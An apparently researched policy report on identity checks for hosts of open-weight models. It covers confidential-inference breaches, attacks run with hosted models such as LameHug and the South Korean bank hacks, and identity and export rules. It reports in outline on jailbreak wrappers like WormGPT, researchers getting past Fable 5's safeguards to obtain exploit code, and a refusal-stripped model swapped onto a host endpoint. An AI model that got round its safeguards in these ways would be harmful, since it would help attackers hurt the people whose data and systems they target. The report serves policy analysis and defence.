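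5. Inside the machine, one program decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model, and the answer goes back to the user encrypted.

Public logs can keep old certificates so an auditor can later check what was running on a given day. The user still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever reviewed the code.

When confidential inference works, the host's staff can't look at a suspicious conversation, and the host has no readable prompts to give the police. The host could run an automatic filter inside the protected machine, and attestation would prove that the filter was running. But the filter's code would normally be public, so an attacker could study it. If the filter reported users to the host, it would also break the promise of privacy unless the host had told them about it beforehand.

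Confidential inference prevents the company that takes the order from reading prompts, but the company can still check customers' identities, for example by requiring a passport. It also sees the account, the payment, the IP address, and the time and approximate size of each request. If it asks for no identification and the customer pays with a prepaid token, it has neither a name nor any content, and an investigator would have to rely on network records and the payment trail.

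### Who uses it, and what went wrong in November

Three smaller hosts, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, advertise protected hardware as a reason to choose them. Among the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on protected hardware, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, as Miller reports.

Confidential inference volumes are small so far. Phala, which sells only confidential inference, received about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month to November 11. That was between 0.16% and 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. Most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter.

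That traffic stopped when OpenRouter disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI hosts, and someone had tried to use them. Moore's test is good evidence that honest users have reason to want private prompts, since an ordinary host can leak them. The test also exposed a leak at a host whose business was preventing them. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring system outside the protected hardware.

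Between November 6 and 8, an attacker combined two weaknesses in NEAR AI's code to run malicious code inside the protected machine while its protection was on. An attestation shows which program is running and remains valid even if that program has a security hole. The company teemoon, which had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July, noticed in August that the vulnerable controls had no password but missed the other steps that made the attack possible.

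Venice's problem was in an unencrypted part of the message. A researcher known as KTibow found that Venice's own server rewrites the key used to encrypt each answer, so an insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no host that pays outsiders for finding flaws in it.

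## Has anonymous access to hosted open models led to documented misuse?

Attackers have used hosted open-weight models against Ukrainian officials and, very probably, South Korean banks. The public evidence doesn't show that either attack depended on a host failing to ask who its customer was. In the Ukrainian case, the attackers used keys from other people's accounts. In the South Korean case, the attacker probably bought access from a reseller, and the published findings don't cover what the reseller knew about its customer.

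### LameHug

Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) discovered malware called LameHug on July 10, 2025 and described it publicly a week later, according to the security company Cato Networks (2025). The malware arrived in emails to government officials that appeared to come from a Ukrainian ministry. It then gathered basic information about the computer, looked for Office, text and PDF documents, and sent copies to the attackers, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a summary by Ukraine's state communications security agency (SSSCIP). CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Some reports call it PROMPTSTEAL, which MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods lists as another name for LameHug (*LAMEHUG*, 2026).

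The LameHug malware contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks and used an open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to turn them into Windows commands. According to the English text of CERT-UA's alert in the AI Incident Database, the malware reached the model through the API of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models.

Researchers disagree about how the attackers got access. Fishbein treats LameHug as the clearest real example of an attacker using a free tier. Hugging Face gives free accounts to people who provide no payment method, and the security company Splunk had reported no credentials inside the malware. But in *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, counted 284 different Hugging Face keys across a range of samples. Those keys had leaked in a collection of stolen credentials seen in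 2023. Cato Networks put the number at about 270, and according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Google also warned that the group was using stolen keys.

The evidence for leaked keys is much stronger. Two companies each counted more than 250 keys, and it is unlikely that both were wrong. Splunk may have examined a variant without any keys, since CERT-UA had found at least two further variants of the malware.

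Hugging Face therefore had only the information that the rightful owners of those accounts had given it, and none about the attackers. If it had required a passport at sign-up, its records would have identified the victims of the leak. Cancelling the keys would have been more useful. SentinelLABS explains that the attackers included many keys so that the malware would keep working after a host blocked some of them, and that revoking the keys could stop it.

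The model probably added little to the attack. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 19 GB of memory by the estimate used earlier, so the attackers could have run it on a good gaming graphics card. They could also have written the commands into the malware themselves, since listing files and copying documents are routine tasks. Using an outside host helped hide the attack, however, because the malware's traffic to the host is hard to tell apart from legitimate use.

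Cato Networks judged LameHug a proof of concept, while Google lists it as "observed in operations". Both can be right if APT28 was testing a new method on real targets.

### Other malware and criminal chat assistants

Only one of the five malware families in Fishbein's list, LameHug, used a hosted open model. MalTerminal and PROMPTFLUX called closed models from OpenAI and Google with keys of unknown origin. QUIETVAULT used whatever AI tools the victim had already installed. PromptLock, which turned out to be a research project at New York University, ran OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on the infected computer, so no host could have checked the user.

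Some evidence suggests that such malware was rare in 2025. SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files, for keys in the formats that large AI providers use. It found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and careless programmers had probably left most of the keys there.

That search would have missed any program that used a keyless service, since such a program wouldn't contain a key. SentinelLABS also searched for prompts, which any program that queries a model has to contain or obtain. This turned up many tools for attacking computers, but SentinelLABS still concluded that malware using language models was limited and largely experimental. In the 2026 attacks described below, a person directed an agent from a server, and a search of malware files would not necessarily find those attacks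 either.

Criminals can also buy subscriptions to chat assistants such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers on underground forums advertise as having no content filter. According to SentinelLABS, many are ChatGPT with added instructions intended to get around OpenAI's safety rules. Fishbein describes the products as a mixture of retrained open-weight models and wrappers, which are programs that pass the buyer's question to a commercial model. Fishbein rates the assistants well below the best closed models and considers them useful mainly for phishing emails and simple malware.

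When an assistant is a wrapper around a hosted model, the host's customer is the seller of the assistant, and the users are the seller's customers. A passport check at the host would identify the seller at best. Police who found the seller could get a list of buyers, but a business that sells to criminals has little reason to record their real names.

A seller could run a retrained open model on their own hardware, on a rented GPU, or at a host that accepts altered weights. Neither SentinelLABS nor Fishbein traces any of the assistants to a particular host of open models. The assistants show that criminals will pay for a model that doesn't refuse, but they are poor evidence about sign-up checks at those hosts.

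### Attacks on governments and companies in June 2026

The next case involves a much more capable open model. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign the company found while tracking servers linked to known malware. One server had an open directory, a folder whose contents anyone on the internet can list and read. It held 2,431 files, including victims' source code, attack scripts and logs written in Chinese.

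The intruders had broken into a Thai government system that held employees' national identity numbers and an Afghan one that held citizens' complaints. They had also broken into two Taiwanese companies and scanned more than 5,890 government servers in ten countries. Hunt.io considers the evidence consistent with attackers based in China but names no group.

The intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the work, while DeepSeek planned the attacks and wrote the scripts. A coding agent can run on another company's model, so a report that an attacker used "Claude" may refer to Claude Code without an Anthropic model.

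Hunt.io doesn't identify the company that ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for the intruders. The intruders could have used DeepSeek's own service, another host, a reseller or rented machines, and each would have left different records. The logs covered sessions from June 8 to 12, and Hunt.io notified the victims on July 6. Hunt.io doesn't say whether anyone at a host had noticed the intrusions by then.

### The South Korean bank attacks

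The most serious case, a series of hacks of South Korean financial institutions, became public on September 30, 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on October 6 that the attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, including names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. About 25,000 of the victims were at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. By October 9, at least nine banks had been targeted, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

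CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified servers associated with a campaign against South Korean banks. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the security company found from these servers that the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source agent from China that tests a system's defences by attacking it, to find weaknesses in the banks' systems and break in. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and its main model here was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with the open model GLM-5.3 and with xAI's Grok 4.6.

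Coker also reports that the attacker asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups where stolen Korean data was on sale, but it isn't clear that Anthropic's model answered. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that GLM or Grok powered some of the Claude Code sessions, and the report it summarises doesn't identify the model used in the others.

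The attacker almost certainly didn't run DeepSeek at home. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists the October version of the model as open-weight, with 552 billion parameters. Running it at 4 bits takes about 331 GB of memory, or five H100s, which cost $125,000 at the price used earlier. At hosted prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, a thousand of the agent jobs priced earlier would cost $420. The South Korean case is therefore a much better example than the Ukrainian one of a host giving an attacker something otherwise hard to get.

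The evidence on how the attacker got access is thin and third-hand. Bot Mutiny relays a passage that the news site BleepingComputer quoted from CrowdStrike, which wrote that the attacker "likely" reached DeepSeek through a reseller. CrowdStrike was also only fairly sure that the service was a reseller. If it was, the reseller was the customer of the company running the model, as a router would be. The reseller may have had the attacker's name, a card payment, a cryptocurrency address or only an email address. How the attacker reached GLM and Grok is also unknown.

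### How CrowdStrike traced the suspect

CrowdStrike found the suspect through the attacker's mistakes. According to Coker, the company linked the attacks to a single IP address. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had an open directory containing a document with instructions for the model. The document mentioned another address, in Hong Kong, where CrowdStrike found more open directories containing Claude Code session histories.

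In one of those sessions, the attacker asked for a security researcher's CV, giving an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, China, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike thought the personal details in the session probably belonged to the attacker, but the CV could have been for someone else or contained lies. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and the attacker's identity was still unconfirmed when it published its findings.

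Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the suspect "wasn't hiding behind an anonymous account". The case shows that investigators can find a careless attacker without such a register. But CrowdStrike's published findings don't establish what kind of account the attacker had, and the attacker probably used a reseller, which is a reason to doubt Avis's description. A verified name on the account could have confirmed or ruled out the suspect, which a CV can't do. It would have done less to protect the 68,000 people, unless someone at the host or reseller had noticed the attacks while they were happening.

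The developer of ARTEX responded by closing the tool's source code and ending public releases and support, The Straits Times reported. The developer said the tool was meant for security testing. People who already had a copy could keep using it with any model that accepted their requests.

### What share of cases turned on missing identification?

In at least three documented attacks, the attackers used open models that they didn't run on the victim's machine:

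| Attack | Open model | Who served it | Whose account | How the AI use came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face | Other people's, through leaked keys | Investigators analysed the malware |
| Governments and companies, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | The attackers left files open |
| South Korean financial firms, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | Probably a reseller for DeepSeek; unknown for GLM | Unknown | The attacker left files open |

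The record doesn't allow a meaningful estimate of the share of attacks in which missing identification played a part. It was probably not the cause in Ukraine and may have mattered in the other two attacks, so the count is probably between zero and two of the three. Even a firm count would be weak evidence about attackers in general, because three cases are too few and they came to light in an unusual way.

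In both 2026 cases, researchers learned which models the attackers had used by reading files the attackers had left unprotected. The known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers. Someone who broke into the same banks but protected those files would have looked like an ordinary hacker, and the published account might not have mentioned a language model.

Documented cases could understate or overstate how often attackers use anonymous access, because they leave out the attackers nobody has found. Those attackers may use it more often, since they take more care to hide. But signing up with only an email address takes no particular care, and a careless attacker may do it just because it is the quickest way to get a key. Careful attackers may prefer a stolen account, which points investigators to somebody else, or a model on private hardware. The security company Genians, for instance,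 has found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has experimented with models on its own machines.

Investigators may also know more than they have published. South Korean police were still investigating the bank attacks in October and could have asked the reseller or a host for its records. If they did, the response would be some of the best available evidence on whether identity checks matter, because it would show what a seller of model access knew about a customer who did serious harm.

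### Why hosts report so little

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse on its own service and has a reputation to protect. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a China-linked operation had used Claude Code to automate large-scale intrusions. Google publishes regular reports on attackers' use of AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI in the last quarter of 2025 to speed up researching targets, writing deceptive messages and developing malware.

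Evidence of misuse is more scattered for open models. Dozens of companies may run the same model, and if an attacker moves between them, each sees only part of the activity. A host that stores no prompts can't look back for misuse after a victim comes forward. Hosts also have a commercial reason not to disclose misuse, since doing so could prompt customers to ask what else happened on the same machines.

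Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* is an unusual example of a host describing an incident in detail. It concerns a break-in at the host rather than misuse by a customer. For 53 hours, an intruder replaced the DeepSeek model on one of Prime Intellect's endpoints with a publicly available copy that somebody had altered to stop it refusing requests. Prime Intellect tested the copy afterwards on three standard sets of harmful prompts:

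| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The altered model performed just as well on the two general tests that Prime Intellect ran, so customers doing ordinary work might not have noticed the substitution. The company published the notice on November 19, nine days after the substitution ended, on a page marked for exclusion from search results.

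Prime Intellect contacted every affected customer, so it knew which accounts had used the endpoint. It advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review the answers they had received. But because the company doesn't log requests, it could not check for itself whether anyone had asked the altered model for something dangerous. Without logs, having every customer's passport on file would not have helped it find out.

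## Which identity rules already bind cloud and inference hosts?

No American rule now in force requires a host to verify who is sending prompts to an open-weight model. The closest is a Commerce Department rule, proposed in January 2024 but not finalized, that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Its definitions probably leave out most inference. American hosts must obey sanctions and export controls, which limit whom they may serve but don't prescribe how to identify customers. China has real-name rules for AI services, and the European Union has no equivalent.

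### The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

The American proposal began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain records. Those who bought through a foreign reseller were even harder to trace. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. The order, issued on the last full day of Trump's first term, doesn't mention AI.

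President Joe Biden extended the scheme to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Under the order, Commerce had to require a report whenever a foreigner used an American cloud to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It also had to make American providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, combined the two orders in one draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024.

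### What the 2024 proposal would require

The proposal covers American companies that offer IaaS, including American resellers, but not their foreign subsidiaries. Each company would write a customer identification program suited to its size, its products and the risks they carry.

The company would first have to work out whether a customer is foreign. A "United States person" includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. Once a company has established with reasonable care that a customer and its owners all fit that description, the rest of the program doesn't apply to them. From a foreign customer, it would have to collect at least the following before opening an account:

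- a full legal name, or every name a business trades under;
- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the product;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

If the customer is a business, the company would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the business or exercises substantial control over it.

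The company would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Trump's order had listed a national identification number among the records to keep, but Commerce left it out because it judged that checking such numbers would be too burdensome and wasn't necessary. The proposal therefore requires everything on the email, telephone and payment rungs of the identification ladder described earlier. It also requires the company to verify the customer's name, but not necessarily with a passport. The minimum list doesn't cover what the customer wants the computing for, except where the customer is training a large model.

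Each program would have to state when the company refuses an account, what customers may do before they are verified, and when the company closes an account. Companies would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. They would also certify their programs to Commerce every year and report how many foreign accounts they had failed to verify.

American resellers would have the same duties as the companies that supply them, though they could adopt the supplier's program. Commerce has no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal would regulate them through their American suppliers. An American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own program, and would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the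 relationship within 30 days.

Commerce could let a provider substitute monitoring for verification, exempting it from most of these requirements if it ran an approved programme for detecting and responding to suspicious behaviour, such as odd identity documents or unusual account activity. Joining a group that shares threat data and cooperating voluntarily with the police would count in the provider's favour.

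### The separate duty to report training

Even an exempt provider would have to report the training of large models. It would have 15 days to report once it knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a model that met Commerce's technical conditions. The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of calculations in the training run, its start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished weights from theft.

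Commerce left the technical conditions for later, so the proposal doesn't specify how large a model must be for its training to trigger a report. But it defines training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That would include retraining an existing open-weight model to stop it refusing requests, so a foreign customer who did this on rented GPUs could trigger a report if the model met the conditions. Running the retrained model afterwards would not trigger one, however heavily the customer used it, because a model doesn't learn from data during ordinary inference.

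### Is a model endpoint "infrastructure"?

The identity checks apply only to IaaS, so the hosts they would cover depend on how that term is defined. An IaaS product, including a free or trial offer, provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and lets the customer run software that is "not predefined", including operating systems and applications. The definition doesn't mention inference, so the table below is an analysis of its wording, not a ruling by Commerce.

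| Product | What the customer can run on it | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual server | Any operating system and programs | Yes; virtual private servers are a named example |
| Serverless GPU | The customer's own container, with any model | Almost certainly |
| Shared model endpoint | Prompts to a model that the host has installed | Probably not |
| Router | Prompts to models that other companies have installed | Probably not, with more doubt |

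The definition covers serverless GPU firms, even though they start and stop the machines themselves. It includes "managed" products, where the provider handles part of the setup, as long as the customer supplies the program. The proposal would therefore reach the firms that know least about how customers use a model.

A customer of a shared endpoint doesn't deploy anything, because the host has already chosen the model and the software that runs it. A prompt may contain a computer program, but the model processes it as text and doesn't execute it.

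However, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its commentary that the definition covers all services in which customers contract for access to hardware they don't manage. Its examples include proxy services, which pass internet traffic along, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. Neither normally lets a customer install an operating system. On that reading, an endpoint could qualify because its customers pay for time on somebody else's GPUs, and a router could qualify because it forwards traffic much as a proxy does. Some companies had asked Commerce in 2021 to exclude ready-made software services from the rules, and Commerce replied only that it had considered all the comments. The rule's wording would normally carry more weight than the commentary, so "probably not" seems the better answer for both products.

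The rule is harder to apply to a host that lets customers upload small sets of extra weights, as Weights & Biases does. The customer supplies the weights, but they are numbers and not a program in the usual sense. An agent service that executes code on the host's machines fits the definition better, because the customer can have it run almost any program. A host whose model service falls outside the rule could therefore become subject to it by adding a code-running tool.

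Even if Commerce decided that inference counts as infrastructure, the proposed rule might not cover access without an API key. The duty to verify begins when a foreigner obtains an account, which the proposal defines as a formal business relationship with recorded transactions. A visitor who sends a prompt without registering arguably has no such relationship with the host.

The checks also wouldn't automatically extend to the users of a cloud's customers. Suppose a French inference company rents GPUs from an American cloud and sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cloud would have to verify the French company and its owners. It would have to make the company verify its own users only if the company were a foreign reseller, meaning one that supplies IaaS to others. If inference isn't IaaS, the company isn't a reseller, and its users remain unknown to the cloud. If the inference company were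 American, the cloud wouldn't have to verify even the company.

### Where the proposal stands

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110 but not Order 13984, which he had issued in his first term. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a White House message to Congress in the session that began that month, still listed Order 13984 among the amendments to the government's main order on cyber sanctions.

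The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports and most of the basis for the duties on foreign resellers. The instruction to verify foreign customers survives, and Order 13984 mentions people who rent from another tenant, which might support a weaker rule on resellers. Commerce could still finish a narrower version of the rule. But comments on the draft closed on April 29, 2024, and there has been no public sign of a final rule since, so the customer identification program currently binds no one. Commerce had expected to give companies about a year to comply after publishing the final rule.

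### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls and sanctions already apply to hosts, and the customer identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would only have added to them, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a foreign company can often rent the same chips by the hour. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally treated the use of software over the internet as a service rather than an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), industry relies on three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the bureau's website.

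In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that narrowed this freedom a little. It warned chip exporters and cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer will train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also published warning signs to look for in new customers. The guidance gives cloud companies a reason to ask foreign customers what they are training, but it has little bearing on customers who only send prompts to a finished model.

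A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. A host that needed a licence to serve certain foreigners would have to find out which of its customers they were, though the act itself wouldn't require anyone to identify customers. Querying a hosted model means using the host's chips remotely, so the act could cover inference, depending on the rules BIS wrote.

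The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that appeared on June 26, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that companies need legal clarity before they will report customers they suspect.

Sanctions are broader in that they can cover services as well as goods and technology. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps lists of people and companies Americans may not do business with, and restricts dealings with some whole countries. Its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. An American host that sells tokens to someone on one of these lists can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was.

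That gives hosts a reason to screen names and block certain countries, but the law doesn't require ordinary software companies to verify every customer, as banks must. A host that holds only an email address can check the customer's IP address against a list of embargoed countries, but it has no name to check against the list of sanctioned people. The law behind most sanctions also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and at least one company has argued in court that a model's answers qualify.

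### When Anthropic had to know its users' nationality

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of an AI model for the first time. The episode concerned two closed models, but it shows what happens when a company suddenly has to sort many users by a fact it has never checked.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report.

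On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick containing an order that took effect immediately. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day.

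Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A card number, telephone number or IP address may suggest where a person lives or banks, but none shows citizenship. A French student in Boston could have an American card, phone and IP address, but would still have needed a licence.

The 2024 proposal wouldn't have solved this problem. It counts anyone located in the United States as a United States person, so a company following it wouldn't have had to verify the French student. The export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, with some exceptions such as refugees. A customer identification program built for one set of rules would have misclassified such people under the other.

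The government backed down in stages:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| June 23 | A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

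Commerce attached a list of approved entities to its June 26 letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic then had to know only which organisation a user belonged to, which is much easier to establish than each person's nationality. This works for a few chosen partners, but it couldn't have brought back Fable, which had been open to the general public.

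Fable returned after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The filter settled the matter, and Anthropic never had to identify its public users.

### Would the June order stand up, and could it reach open models?

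The legal basis was doubtful from the start. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with existing rules on ordinary software, under which giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program isn't such a release, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also doubts a reply Commerce could make, that rivals can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, because BIS has held that merely potential access to technology isn't a release.

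Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls that step unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. Commerce withdrew the order within three weeks, so it remains unsettled whether a prompt from abroad is an export.

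If it were, the duty could extend well beyond Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on any system that sends prompts to a restricted model, including internal tools and agents. A router is such a system, so it would have to know the nationality of its customers, and perhaps of its customers' customers.

Open-weight models would be harder to control this way. Export rules generally exclude software and technology that the owner has published, and according to the Harvard essay, even Anthropic had a plausible claim to that exception because so many people used Fable. The claim is far stronger for weights that anyone may download. A foreign user could also avoid a licence requirement on American hosts by sending the same prompt to a host in another country.

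Anthropic gave the tasks from Amazon's report to several other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable added nothing new, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. The order cut off all users' access to Fable, but no comparable order stopped anyone from using Kimi.

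### Real names in China, and traceability in Europe

China has the most direct identity rule for AI services. Its 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text as well as fake images and voices, require providers to verify users' real identities through a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company registration number or the national online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish content through their services. A phone number is enough because Chinese telephone companies must register subscribers under their real names.

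The rule applies to services within mainland China. It doesn't clearly require a Chinese host to verify a customer in Brazil, and it doesn't bind a Brazilian host that runs a Chinese model. If the suspected reseller in the South Korean bank attacks served the public in mainland China, the rule covered it, and the reseller should have been able to link the attacker to at least a registered phone number.

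In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect and check the identity of the traders who sell through them. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies that register internet domain names to verify their customers' details. Neither requirement covers people who rent computing or send prompts. The AI Act puts duties on the developers of models and on companies that supply or use AI systems, but it doesn't require hosts to identify users. European privacy law bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need, so a host that demanded passports on its own initiative would have to justify it.

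Europe has done more to help investigators reach existing records. Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU member state have been able to directly order cloud and communications companies in another to hand over subscriber data, normally within ten days. Companies only have to produce the data they hold, which may be very little for a free account.

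## How would customer identification be extended from training to inference?

The most detailed plans for checking AI customers' identities cover people who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. These plans use the amount of computation to determine who gets checked. A harmful conversation takes almost none, so extending the plans to inference would require a different trigger as well as a wider definition. Several proposals offer one, but most were written for closed models or specialised biology tools.

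### Why the first proposals aimed at training

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers with very large AI projects. It suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a project's total without looking at the customer's data, and start the checks before the project reached the threshold.

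These checks would suit companies much better than individuals who just want to ask a model a question. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. Its owners and key staff would each give a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, which is more than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require. The customer would also explain in general terms what the computing was for. The cloud company would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of funds was unclear.

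Egan and Heim set the threshold high on purpose. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of customers would meet it, and all of them could afford to comply. Covering every model would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use. They acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but left those to other safeguards. They also left inference for later. In a footnote, they mention oversight of the computing used to run models as a possible future tool.

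In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed extending the checks to American customers as well as foreign ones. They argued that a cloud company can usually tell large-scale training from inference using only billing and technical data. The company might also confirm that a customer deploying a frontier system had any legally required licence, and refuse to run the system if not. Since that customer is the business running the model, applying the scheme to open-weight models would identify the host renting the cloud company's machines but not the host's own users.

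### What the threshold means in prompts

American rules later used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more operations than that, and exempted open-weight models. The Commerce Department never enforced that control and has since repealed it.

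Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K2.7 Code uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so the calculation goes like this:

- One token takes 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10 operations.
- 10^26 operations therefore cover 10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^10), or about 1.6 quadrillion tokens.
- At 1.1 million tokens each, that is 1.4 billion of the agent jobs priced earlier, at a cost of about $1.5 billion.

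(The rule of two operations leaves out some of the work of handling long inputs. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the conclusion would be the same.)

According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026), OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, or 30 trillion a day. If all those tokens went to models the size of Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenRouter's users combined would take 52 days to reach the threshold, or ten days to reach the lower GPT-4 figure. No individual user would come close to either.

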